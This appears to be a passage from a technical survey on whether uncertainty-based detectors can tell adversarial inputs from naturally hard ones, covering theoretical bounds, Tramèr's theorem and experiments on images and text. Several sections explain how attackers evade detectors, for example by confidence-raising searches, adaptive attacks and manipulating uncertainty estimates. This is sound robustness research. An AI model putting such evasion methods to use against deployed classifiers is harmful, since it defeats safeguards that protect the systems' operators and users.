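TV(P₁, P₀) = sup_A |P₁(A) − P₀(A)|

where A can be any set of possible inputs and "sup" means the largest value (strictly, the least upper bound). The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

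The limit follows directly from this definition. Let A be the set of inputs that a detector flags. Its true-positive rate is P₁(A) and its false-positive rate is P₀(A), so

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P₁, P₀)

If the distance is 0.3, for example, a detector that flags 1% of honest inputs can catch at most 31% of attacks. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* gives the corresponding AUROC for the best possible detector as ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.755 here. (*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) is about telling machine-written text from human text, but the mathematics is the same.)

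*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies the bound to monitors that look for failures in AI agents, and notes that the bound covers whatever information the monitor receives. If a detector receives only a difficulty score, the relevant distance is between attackers' scores and honest users' scores. This distance can't be larger than the one between attackers' inputs and honest users' inputs, because every set of scores corresponds to a set of inputs. For example, reducing each image to its predictive entropy can lose a difference between the two groups but can't create one.

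In theory, a detector can reach the limit. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024) applies to a network problem, the smallest possible sum of the false-positive rate and the share of missed attacks is exactly 1 − TV. A detector achieves this by flagging every input that is more probable under P₁ than under P₀, but the operator would have to know both distributions. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that people who build detectors of AI-written essays have an advantage here because they can query the AI systems and study their output, whereas an operator usually can't get samples of future attacks from the attackers.

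Suppose that, in the test set attack, the network misreads a share r of honest images and the attacker draws at random from the same kinds of errors. Let E be the set of images that the network misreads. Then P₁(E) = 1 and P₀(E) = r. No other set has a larger gap between the two probabilities, so the total variation distance is 1 − r. With r = 0.02, the distance is 0.98, and the bound hardly restricts the detector. A perfect error detector would catch every attack and flag only 2% of honest images.

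But the detector could not separate the attacks from the ordinary errors. Within E, the two distributions are identical, so any detector will flag the same share of each, apart from chance variation. If the network gets 200 ordinary images and 20 of the attacker's images wrong, the flagged errors will include about ten ordinary images for every attack. Changing the signal or the threshold will not improve this ratio.

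A single AUROC can hide the problem. Suppose that a signal detects errors with an AUROC of a. A random honest image is one that the network reads correctly with probability 1 − r. Otherwise it is an error, and the signal can only guess whether it or the attack should score higher. The AUROC for detecting attacks is therefore

(1 − r)a + r/2

For the top probability on Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-100 network, the error rate r was about 0.2, and a, the AUROC for separating errors from correct predictions, was 0.87. If an attacker submitted inputs that the network naturally misclassifies, the AUROC for detecting the attack would be about 0.80. That value would suggest a fairly good attack detector, even though the top probability cannot distinguish an attack from a natural error.

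The bound applies to one input at a time. If a source sends n independent inputs, and the distance for a single input is δ, then the distance for the whole batch is at least 1 − 2exp(−nδ²/2), according to *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. With δ = 0.1 and n = 600, the distance is at least 0.90. The bound also does not apply to detectors that use information from outside the input, such as the sender's identity.

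### "Adversarial" test sets

Some well-known collections of hard inputs have "adversarial" in their names, so results about hard inputs are easily mistaken for results about attacks. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unmodified photographs. They downloaded user-labelled pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and ran two versions of ResNet-50, a common network, on ten crops of each picture. They discarded a picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then limited how often each kind of misclassification could appear and picked clear images by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the network test, 1,452 made the shortlist and 80 ended up in the collection.

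The photographs are also hard for networks that were not used to select them. DenseNet-121, for example, got about 2% of them right, although ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on normal photographs of the same classes. The researchers estimate that the graduate students who helped build the dataset got about 90% right.

Most of the pictures in ImageNet-A came from people photographing an insect or an object with no thought of ResNet-50. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them because ResNet-50 failed on them, and argue that real-world images "may be chosen adversarially", but their purpose was to measure networks, not to get a wrong answer out of a working system. If a fraudster used the same files to fool a working system, they would become adversarial inputs. A detector that flags most of ImageNet-A may be an excellent error detector, but an attack detector that did so would be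 raising false alarms.

*Adversarial NLI* is a less clear case, because the people who wrote its examples intended to fool the model. Nie and colleagues compare these writers to "white hat" hackers, who look for weaknesses with the owner's permission. The writers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. If the model's answer differed from the writer's, other people checked which was right.

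In *Adversarial NLI*, writers tried to fool a model but usually failed. Over three rounds, the model disagreed with them on 18.5% of the examples, and checkers confirmed only about half of those as errors. The test sets contain only confirmed errors, but the training set also includes the much larger number of examples that the model got right. Most of the training examples were therefore easy for that model.

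"Adversary" has more than one meaning even within this research. Nie and colleagues first use it for the human writer and later for the model the writer is trying to fool. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) also uses it for the model. In their paper on *Dynabench*, a platform for collecting examples that fool a model but not another person, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) use "adversarial" to mean the worst case rather than the average one. None of these meanings requires that anyone want to harm the model's operator.

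Some of the examples resemble real attacks. In Dynabench's hate speech task, trained analysts wrote messages to trick a classifier, as someone might to get abuse past a filter. Other examples may be closer to the scrawled 7. *Beat the AI* (2020) collected reading-comprehension questions written by people and kept only those that the model got wrong. Kiela and colleagues report that with stronger models, the questions took longer to write and people answered them less accurately. Selecting for a good model's errors seems to have produced some questions that are hard for people as well as models.

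### Is the error all that matters?

An operator might reply that the distinction between hard and adversarial inputs is unimportant, because the harm comes from the error. A self-driving car that misses a stop sign may cause a crash whether a vandal covered the sign or the wind blew it over. Gilmer and colleagues use both examples and conclude that errors found by attackers "are still just errors" and worth removing if possible. On this view, the system should flag every probable error, regardless of its source.

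A simple calculation supports this. Suppose that a wrong answer costs c and that abstaining, for instance by passing the case to a person, costs a. Then the system should abstain on input x whenever

P(error | x) · c > a

The sender's intentions do not appear in this rule. They matter only if they change the probability of an error.

Jaeger and colleagues define failure detection similarly, as returning the model's prediction if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise filtering out the input. They criticise researchers who test detectors on finding "outliers" when the stated purpose is to find errors. It is often unclear which inputs count as outliers, and a detector gets credit on the usual test for accepting a familiar-looking image even if the classifier gets it wrong. One could make the same complaint about testing on "attacks", because an operator can check a prediction against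 the right answer but often has no way to find out what the person who submitted the input intended.

Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, designed a single detector for both natural and adversarial errors. It runs the classifier on an image and on its mirror image, and rejects the image if the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities is too large. The system can use it to abstain without identifying which kind of error it has found.

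This is a good argument for abstaining, but other responses depend on who sent the input. Suppose that blocking a sender brings a benefit b if the sender is an attacker and does harm h if not. Blocking is worthwhile when

P(attack | x) · b > (1 − P(attack | x)) · h

If a network makes 200 honest errors and receives 20 successful attacks drawn from the same distribution, the chance that a misread image is an attack is 1 in 11, even if the operator is certain that the network misread it. A bank that blocked and investigated the sender of every misread cheque would therefore do so to ten honest customers for each fraudster. If the bank counted errors as attacks, its count would also rise whenever it opened a branch where customers cross their sevens in a way the network misreads.

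An attacker can also do more harm than honest users by repeating a single error. In Goodfellow's example, honest users cause errors on 2% of inputs, while an attacker who has found one of those errors can resubmit the same image and cause an error almost every time. If a fixed detector flags that image, the model can abstain on every copy, but if the detector misses it, it will miss every identical copy too, and the low error rate on ordinary images will be a poor guide to the losses.

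The design of an error detector may depend on whether attackers are present. Bahat and colleagues use their simple mirror-image score against attacks, but for natural errors they recommend a more elaborate detector with a trained network, since no one is trying to exploit its weaknesses. They warn that if a system uses both detectors, an attacker might trick the trained network into rejecting images that the classifier got right. This could benefit an attacker who wants to cause delays.

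Flagging errors does not catch attacks in which the model works as designed. Gilmer and colleagues point out that people already commit cheque fraud without fooling a neural network. They add that a misread amount might hurt the fraudster, because a bank teller who compared the cheque with the transaction would notice the mismatch and reverse the payment sooner. A thief with a stolen cheque is therefore better off writing the amount clearly. It is reasonable to say that the bank, not the network, should catch this theft by checking the signature or the account, but that means giving up the claim that only the error matters.

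## Do attacked inputs look hard to the model?

Attacked inputs have looked harder to the model than unattacked ones in some experiments but not in others, and there are good arguments for expecting either result. Much depends on how far the attacker pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

Attacked images might look hard to a model if they fall outside the kind of data it was trained on. Realistic photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel patterns, and a network learns only from examples in that part. If an attack moves an image out of it, the network has to extrapolate. Several networks trained for the same task would probably extrapolate differently, so their mutual information should be high. Smith and Gal adopt this hypothesis. They prefer uncertainty to a direct measure of an image's distance from realistic images because distance in pixels is a poor guide to whether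 two images look alike, and because models of the density of natural images are difficult to scale up.

Attacked inputs may not look hard to the model, because most attacks search for a change that lowers the probability of the right class or raises that of a chosen wrong class. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, a search that continues for long enough tends to leave nearly all of the probability on one wrong class, which makes the entropy low.

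Suppose a network chooses between "cat" and "dog" and gives an unaltered photograph of a cat a 95% probability of "cat". The predictive entropy is 0.29 bits. If an attacker alters the photograph and stops as soon as "dog" reaches 51%, the entropy is 1.00 bit, and the altered image looks much harder than the original. If the attacker continues until "dog" reaches 95%, the two images have the same entropy. At 99%, the altered image has an entropy of 0.08 bits and looks easier than the original. Mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, so it is also at most 0.08 bits, however far the altered image lies from the training data.

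### Ambiguous digits and confident nonsense

Smith and Gal first tested whether mutual information can distinguish unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones. They blended pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. One averages the digits pixel by pixel, which produces a double exposure unlike anything in the training set. The other compresses each digit into a short code, averages the two codes and rebuilds an image from the result, which produces a plausible handwritten shape that could be either digit.

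Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of image wherever the class was unclear. Mutual information peaked clearly among the double exposures but stayed roughly constant among the plausible shapes. Smith and Gal found the same difference when they compared about 3,000 images halfway between digits of different classes. In this test, mutual information behaved as the hopeful argument requires, and would not flag the scrawled 7.

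The same network also had what Smith and Gal call "holes" in its uncertainty. They compressed the digits into codes of two numbers, so that every point on a plane corresponded to an image, and mapped the uncertainty across the plane. Close to the training digits, the uncertainty looked reasonable. In some regions farther away, the network was very confident about shapes that were not digits, including a scribble that it classified as a 2. An attacker's search could end in one of these holes. Combining several dropout networks, each trained from a different starting point, removed some of them.

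Results on photographs also cast doubt on whether mutual information is the best measure of unfamiliarity. Schweighofer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on four image collections and tested them on images from other collections, in 16 pairings. Measures of disagreement between the networks, including mutual information, did best in only one pairing. In the others, total uncertainty or the uncertainty within the predictions did better. Disagreement had an advantage on CIFAR-10 photographs with moderate blur, noise or other corruption, but not when the corruption was severe.

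### When attacked images look easy

For a more realistic test of attacks, Smith and Gal used photographs of cats and dogs. They took a network already trained on ImageNet, replaced its final layer, and trained the new part on these photographs. They then ran each image through the network 20 times, with dropout only in the new part, and tested whether the outputs could distinguish attacked photographs from ordinary test photographs and from copies with random noise.

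The experiments used three attacks. The fast gradient method (FGM) changes all the pixels in a single step, in the direction that most increases the network's error. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps, and the momentum iterative method (MIM) also carries over some of the direction of earlier steps. An attack's strength is the largest change it can make to any pixel value.

| Attack | Strength | AUROC of entropy | AUROC of mutual information | Attacks that changed the label |
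|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 5 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 90% |
| MIM | 5 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 92% |
| FGM | 5 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 56% |
| BIM | 10 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 92% |
| MIM | 10 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 91% |
| FGM | 10 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 55% |

An AUROC of 0.07 means that a random attacked photograph had higher entropy than a random unattacked one only 7% of the time, so the network was usually more confident about the attacked photographs. Entropy could still separate the two groups much better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.5) if low entropy, rather than high, were treated as the sign of an attack.

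A detector that flagged low entropy instead of high entropy would have an AUROC of 0.93 here. But it would also flag the unattacked photographs that are easiest for the network, and it would miss attacks that stop near the decision boundary. To choose correctly whether to flag low or high entropy, the operator would have to know in advance how confident the network will be about the attacker's images.

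Mutual information can be higher for attacked photographs even though entropy is much lower, because an attack can make the network more confident while the runs still disagree slightly. Suppose that two runs on an ordinary photograph both give the probabilities (0.9, 0.1). The entropy is 0.47 bits, and the mutual information is 0 because the runs agree. If two runs on an attacked photograph give (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.04), the entropy is only 0.14 bits, but the mutual information is 0.02 bits.

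Mutual information was therefore the better signal, but an AUROC of 0.73 is weak for an alarm. The test may understate what an ensemble could do, because the 20 runs shared every layer except the new part, which limited how much their predictions could differ.

FGM was almost undetectable. Smith and Gal suspect this is related to its low success rate, but leaving out the failed attacks didn't improve detection. The AUROC of mutual information fell to 0.50 at strength 5 and 0.49 at strength 10.

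*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) found the same overconfidence in CLIP, a widely used model that classifies images by matching them with text descriptions. It tested three strong attacks, each with full access to the model, that changed every pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. On most of 16 datasets, the attacks lowered both CLIP's accuracy and the entropy of its predictions, by amounts that varied with the dataset and the attack. The paper also introduces a training method that makes the entropy of attacked images more consistent with their difficulty. Whether an attack raises or lowers entropy therefore depends partly on the model's training.

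*Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) studies a classifier that distinguishes AI-generated images from natural ones. Without an attack, the classifier made only 33 mistakes on the test set. A single-step attack with a strength of 0.01 reduced its accuracy to 44.71%. Under projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack that takes many steps, it became overconfident in the label "natural". The paper suggests that the attack moved the images into a region of the network's activations that natural images usually occupy. If so, the hopeful argument fails here because it assumes that attacked inputs are unfamiliar to the network.

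Some evidence suggests that attacked inputs do look hard to the model. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), a network correctly classified a clean image with an uncertainty of 0.222. When PGD or a single-step attack altered the image, the network misclassified it with much higher uncertainty, and the increase was larger for PGD. However, the paper shows only example images and doesn't measure how often attacked images score higher than clean ones. Some correctly classified clean images also had high uncertainty, so a low threshold would flag them too.

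### Sixteen detectors and four kinds of image

Weiss and colleagues tested their 16 error detectors on ambiguous, adversarial, corrupted and invalid images. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with four network designs and five training runs of each. A generator made the ambiguous images by blending two classes. The adversarial images came from four standard attacks, and the corrupted ones were ordinary images with noise or other damage. For invalid images, they gave pictures of clothes to the digit networks and digits to the clothing networks.

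The table gives AUROCs on MNIST for six of the detectors. The Mahalanobis distance is between the image's activations and those of training images in the predicted class. The distance ratio compares the image's distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class with that example's distance to the nearest training example of another class.

| Detector | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
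|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Mutual information (dropout) | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Mahalanobis distance (MDSA) | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Distance ratio (DSA) | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Entropy was best at finding ambiguous images, while the distances and the reconstruction error were much better at finding attacks. When an image blends a 1 and a 7, the network splits its probability between those two classes, so the entropy is high. But Weiss and colleagues had included ambiguous images in the training set, so the blend's activations were similar to those of training images and the distance was small. An attacked image can have low entropy and a large distance, because the network puts most of the probability on one class but the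 activations are unlike those of the training images in that class.

The pattern was the same on Fashion-MNIST. Entropy scored 0.92 on ambiguous images and 0.61 on adversarial ones, while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.32 on ambiguous images and 0.86 on adversarial ones.

The AUROC of entropy on attacked images depends partly on how the tester configured the attack, so values of 0.79 and 0.61 don't necessarily contradict the 0.07 for cats and dogs. Weiss and colleagues explain that an attack with the smallest change that flips the label leaves the top probability low, which makes it easy for softmax-based detectors to find. They point out that a stronger attack could push the probability of the wrong class close to 100% and make these detectors ineffective.

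Mutual information performed worse than expected in the interpolation experiment. Its AUROC was higher for ambiguous images than for adversarial ones on both datasets (0.87 against 0.78 on MNIST, and 0.73 against 0.61 on Fashion-MNIST), even though the training set contained ambiguous images. Estimated this way, mutual information would still raise many false alarms on scrawls.

Distance looks like a better attack detector in the table, but it seems to detect unfamiliar images in general, whether or not they come from an attacker. Weiss and colleagues compared each kind of image only with normal images, so the 0.94 measures how often an attacked digit scored above a normal digit, not how often it scored above a corrupted one. The AUROCs for corrupted and invalid images (0.87 and 0.98) suggest that their scores overlapped a lot with those of attacked digits. A smudge on the scanner could therefore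 set off the same alarm as a fraudster's attack.

The other problem is the training data. Weiss and colleagues deliberately made the ambiguous images familiar, to separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity. An operator whose training set contains few illegible digits can't expect the same result, since a scrawl might then be both ambiguous and far from the training data. The AUROC of 0.31 is also a little strange, because a distance that didn't respond to ambiguity should give about 0.5. Ambiguous digits were usually closer to the training data than normal ones were, perhaps because the generator's images were more uniform than human handwriting.

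Weiss and colleagues recommend using several different detectors. An image with high entropy and a small distance is probably ambiguous, and a person should look at it. An image with low entropy and a large distance may be an attack or a benign image of an unfamiliar kind.

### Attacks that stop at the decision boundary

Attacks on text classifiers usually replace words with near-synonyms or make small spelling changes, trying one edit after another and stopping when the label changes. The resulting text therefore tends to lie just across the decision boundary, with almost equal probabilities for the top two classes.

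In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) suspected that detectors were relying on attacked texts having small margins. They examined a leading detector, RDE, which estimates how densely the training examples of the predicted class occupy the region around a text's activations. RDE was supposed to recognise unusual texts, but it was mostly recognising texts with small margins. The attacks it caught had small margins on average, and it tended to miss those with large margins.

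They then changed the attacks so that the search continued until the wrong class reached a set probability, 0.9 in most tests. The model's predictions on the attacked texts were then about as confident, on average, as its predictions on natural ones. The longer search hardly affected the quality of the text. On SST-2, a film-review dataset, human raters scored how well the altered texts preserved the original meaning at 3.96 out of 5 for the ordinary attacks and 3.90 for the longer ones.

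The next table shows results for the TextFooler attack on SST-2. Each detector's threshold let it flag at most 10% of natural texts.

| Detector | Attacks caught, ordinary search | AUROC | Attacks caught, longer search | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 64.0% | 0.880 | 31.2% | 0.819 |
| RDE | 62.9% | 0.865 | 31.9% | 0.815 |
| Neighbour distance | 64.0% | 0.879 | 20.7% | 0.816 |
| ADDMU (Yin and colleagues' method) | 67.1% | 0.888 | 62.0% | 0.880 |

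The true-positive rate of the first three detectors fell by half or more. Their AUROC fell much less, because it also covers thresholds with many more false alarms.

RDE, one of the older detectors, became a poor detector on the longer attacks, but it still caught about three times as many as random flagging would at the same false-positive rate. Yin and colleagues describe the older detectors as worse than random guessing on these attacks because they compare F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with the 0.5 that a coin toss would get by flagging half of all texts. This is misleading, since flagging 10% of texts at random would give an F1 of only about 0.17, far below RDE's 0.45.

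ADDMU combines two kinds of uncertainty. For one, it runs the text through the network ten times with dropout and measures the variance of the probabilities. For the other, it hides randomly chosen words in up to 100 copies of the text and measures how far the probability of the original label falls on average. It compares both numbers with those of clean texts and converts each into a p-value, the chance that a clean text would score at least as high. If the p-values are q₁ and q₂, the combined score is

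log q = log q₁ + log q₂

and a very low value suggests an attack. The method works on confident attacks because the label can still depend on a few carefully chosen words. Hiding those words lowers its probability even if the model was 90% sure of it.

ADDMU also did worse in other tests. On SNLI, where the model judges the relation between two sentences, the share of TextFooler attacks it caught fell from 68.9% to 53.6%. Yin and colleagues used attacked texts from the validation set to choose ADDMU's settings, so it may do less well against unfamiliar kinds of attack.

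Some of the attacks that ADDMU missed had changed the review's sentiment, so the model was right to change its answer and there was no error for a difficulty signal to detect. Yin and colleagues asked people to relabel the altered reviews. For an attack called BAE on SST-2, 60% of the missed texts had switched between positive and negative, compared with 14% of the texts that ADDMU caught. In one example, the attack had changed "bright" to "bad".

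*USAD* (2026) combines similar ideas to test whole batches of images. One of its statistics measures differences in uncertainty that arise because attacked images lie away from natural ones, and another measures differences in how the images respond to small changes. The experiments used batches of 10 to 80 images, of which 20% to 100% were attacked. The method consistently beat earlier batch tests on attacks that were new to it, and the paper proves that its false-alarm rate stays controlled. Pooling helps because a difference too small to identify one attacked image can become clear over many. But an alarm applies to the whole batch, so the operator still has to find the attacked images. A batch of unattacked photographs taken in fog could also differ from the clean images that the test uses for comparison.

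### Attacked images compared with natural errors

Nearly all of these experiments compare attacks with ordinary inputs, most of which the model gets right. Few compare attacks with the model's natural errors, which is the comparison an operator who already has an error detector needs.

Bahat and colleagues used their mirror-image test to compare attacked inputs with natural errors. They took 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a strong classifier, Inception-ResNet-v2, and plotted the scores of three groups: correctly classified photographs, natural errors, and photographs that the Carlini and Wagner attack had altered to produce a chosen wrong label. The attacked photographs tended to score highest. Their scores were fairly well separated from those of the natural errors, and even better separated from those of the correctly classified photographs. The natural errors and the correctly classified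 photographs overlapped much more.

The AUROCs for separate tasks fit this ordering. The mirror-image score detected natural errors with an AUROC of 0.823, only slightly better than the top probability's 0.806, when a prediction counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. The score's AUROC was 0.966 for a version of the attack that accepted any wrong label.

A likely reason is that the attack depends on a precise pattern of pixel changes. Reflecting the image also reflects the pattern, which may change its effect on the network, although the animal is still easy to recognise. A natural error more often comes from a feature that reflection doesn't change, such as a dog's resemblance to a wolf. Training on reflected images does not seem to remove this difference between attacked images and natural errors. The ImageNet classifier had reflected images in its training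 data, and on CIFAR-10, Bahat and colleagues found no meaningful difference between classifiers trained with and without them.

The mirror-image score also kept working when the attack produced more confident errors. The Carlini and Wagner attack has a setting, k, that controls how far the wrong class must lead. On ImageNet, raising k from 0 to 8 hardly changed the size of the alteration but made the top probability and dropout much worse at detecting it, while the mirror-image score's AUROC stayed close to 1. On CIFAR-10, higher settings reduced the AUROC of both the top probability and dropout to about 0.5 or below. Like ADDMU's hidden words, the mirror-image score measures whether the model's answer is stable rather than whether the model is confident.

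This is the best evidence here that a signal can distinguish attacks from naturally hard inputs, but it has limits. The three-way comparison covers one classifier and one attack, and Bahat and colleagues plot the results without reporting an AUROC for attacks against natural errors. The attacker in these tests also knew nothing about the detector. The test requires a change to the image that preserves the correct answer. Reflection works for dogs but not for handwritten digits, since a reflected 7 is not a valid 7, so the bank would need another change, such as a small shift or zoom. If a fraudster submitted an unaltered scrawl, that change would have no adversarial pixel pattern to disrupt.

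Some natural errors are also much harder to detect than others. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested error detectors for models that connect images with text, using photographs from ImageNet-A. All the detectors did much worse than on ordinary photographs. The paper attributes this mainly to the underlying model's vulnerability to adversarial attacks, but nobody had altered these photographs. The way they were selected may be a better explanation. ImageNet-A includes only photographs for which ResNet-50 gave the right class a probability of at most 15%. This excludes close calls between the right class and a wrong one, which are the errors that confidence detects most easily. The remaining photographs can produce a confident wrong answer, just as a strong attack does.

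## Does the signal hold when the attacker expects it?

In most of the experiments so far, the attackers knew nothing about the detector. An adaptive attacker knows about it and looks for an input that the model gets wrong and the detector does not flag. Yin and colleagues' longer search was a small step in this direction, and it halved the share of attacks that the older text detectors caught.

A test on a fixed attack covers only the images that attack produces. An adaptive attacker can choose any image within the permitted limits, including those. A detector's true-positive rate against the best possible attacker therefore can't be higher than its rate on the fixed attack, and it could be much lower. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports attacks that got past all ten published detectors it examined. Many of the detectors failed even against attackers who did not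 know which detector was in use.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that rejecting an attacked image is almost equivalent to classifying it correctly if computing time doesn't matter.

In his proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε on an image x whose correct label is y if it labels x as y and, for every image x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε, either answers y or rejects. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. The detector's robust risk is the share of images on which it is not robust.

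The theorem turns any such detector into a classifier that never rejects. If the detector's robust risk at distance ε is β, the classifier's robust risk at distance ε/2 is at most β. Given an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.
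3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

Suppose that the detector is robust on x at distance ε, and that an attacker has moved x to x̂, a distance of at most ε/2. If the detector accepts x̂, its label must be right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search is bound to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may come across some other accepted image x′ first, but by the triangle inequality

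d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is also within the distance at which the detector never gives a wrong label. The classifier therefore returns y. It is right under attack wherever the detector was robust, which proves the theorem. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be made into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any other image within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε, and the detector accepts the result, x̂, with a wrong label. Then the classifier gives the same wrong label to every image within ε/2 of x̂, including the one halfway between x and x̂. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier gives only the right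 label, so the attack is impossible.

This second construction rejects every image within ε/2 of a decision boundary, so along with attacks it would probably flag hard but unaltered inputs like the scrawled 7. On unaltered images, the detector is only as accurate as the original classifier is under attack.

### What the theorem implies about published detectors

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two made-up claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier gets 90% of images right when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 4/255. This would have been startling at the time, since the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. The second is that a detector achieves 90% against changes of up to 8/255. Few readers would have known whether that was plausible, but by the theorem it implies the first claim if computing time is ignored.

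Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he estimated an upper bound on the robust risk by adding the false-positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate. One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which add up to 44%, so its claimed robust accuracy was at least 56%. The table shows this detector and four others.

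| Images | Largest change allowed (ε) | Detector's claimed accuracy at ε | Best classifier's accuracy at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.2 in Euclidean distance | at least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 in Euclidean distance | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.0 in Euclidean distance | at least 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 per pixel | at least 76% | 30% |

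The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The detector in the fourth row is one of the two exceptions. The detector in the last row comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel's separate paper on adversarial images.

Either these researchers had made a breakthrough in classification without realizing it, or their detectors were weaker than they thought. Tramèr considers the second explanation more likely, and the evidence supports him. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors. One paper claimed robustness on MNIST to changes that could turn a 7 into a genuine 1. The changes it allowed were larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class.

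Detectors with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem much better. One certified classifier for CIFAR-10 had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes up to 4/255 per pixel, and a certified detector had 37% for changes up to 8/255. At similar accuracy, the option to reject inputs roughly doubled the size of change the system could tolerate, as the theorem predicts.

### What the theorem leaves open

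The classifier in the proof may be far too slow to use, because its second step searches a huge space of images for one that a neural network accepts. No efficient method for this search is known. A practical detector could therefore exist at distance ε even if no practical classifier exists at ε/2.

Tramèr doubts that extra computing time would make such a difference. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and data seems to be the main constraint on robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, these classifiers can already learn to classify every training image correctly under attack, but they do much worse on new images. This is a reason to doubt strong claims, but it doesn't disprove them.

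The theorem also requires the distance between images to be a metric. Patch size violates the triangle inequality, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who sticks a patch on part of an image if we measure the attack that way. It also doesn't cover a fraudster who submits an unaltered scrawl.

Robust risk counts every input that would fool the detector, even if no attacker could find it. A detector with a secret might therefore be safe in practice even if its robust risk is high. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) tests such a detector against attackers who know its design but not its secret string of bits. Detection was 84–90% against two adaptive attacks, compared with 97–98% against attacks that ignored the detector. A better attack could still lower these measured rates, and the operator has to keep the string secret.

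Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, account for computing power and let the attacker submit any input. They prove that for every learnable classification task, at least one of two things exists. One is an attack that fools every defender with much less computing power, and whose inputs those defenders flag no more often than natural ones. The other is a model with a flagging rule that withstands every attacker with much less computing power. "Much less" means roughly the square root of the other side's computing power. The theorem doesn't establish which of the two exists for a task such as recognizing handwritten digits.

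Detection fails on one constructed task. Each natural input contains an encryption key, a bit (0 or 1) and an encrypted copy of that bit, and the right answer is the encrypted bit. A model can easily learn to copy the unencrypted bit instead. The attacker replaces the unencrypted bit with a random one, so the model is wrong half the time. In half of the attacker's inputs, the two bits don't match, which never happens in natural inputs, so the total variation distance between the two kinds of input is ½. A detector with unlimited computing power could find the mismatches, but one that can't break the encryption does no better than guessing. Total variation distance can therefore greatly overstate how well a detector with limited computing power can do.

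Gluch and colleagues construct an example of a task with many valid answers where extra computation after the input arrives provably helps the defender. Experience with real systems is mixed. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation in which none of the image defences that did extra computation on each input improved on fixed models. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) studied reasoning models and left open whether more computation would reduce the attacker's success to zero in all settings.

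### Lowering and raising uncertainty

An attacker can also manipulate the difficulty signal without changing the model's answer. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes two such attacks. If U(x) is the uncertainty that the system computes for input x, and δ is a change no larger than ε, then

overconfidence attack: minimise U(x + δ)

underconfidence attack: maximise U(x + δ)

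An image has no correct value of U, so the paper judges an uncertainty measure by how closely it tracks the chance of error. Both attacks are designed to stop the measure from tracking it.

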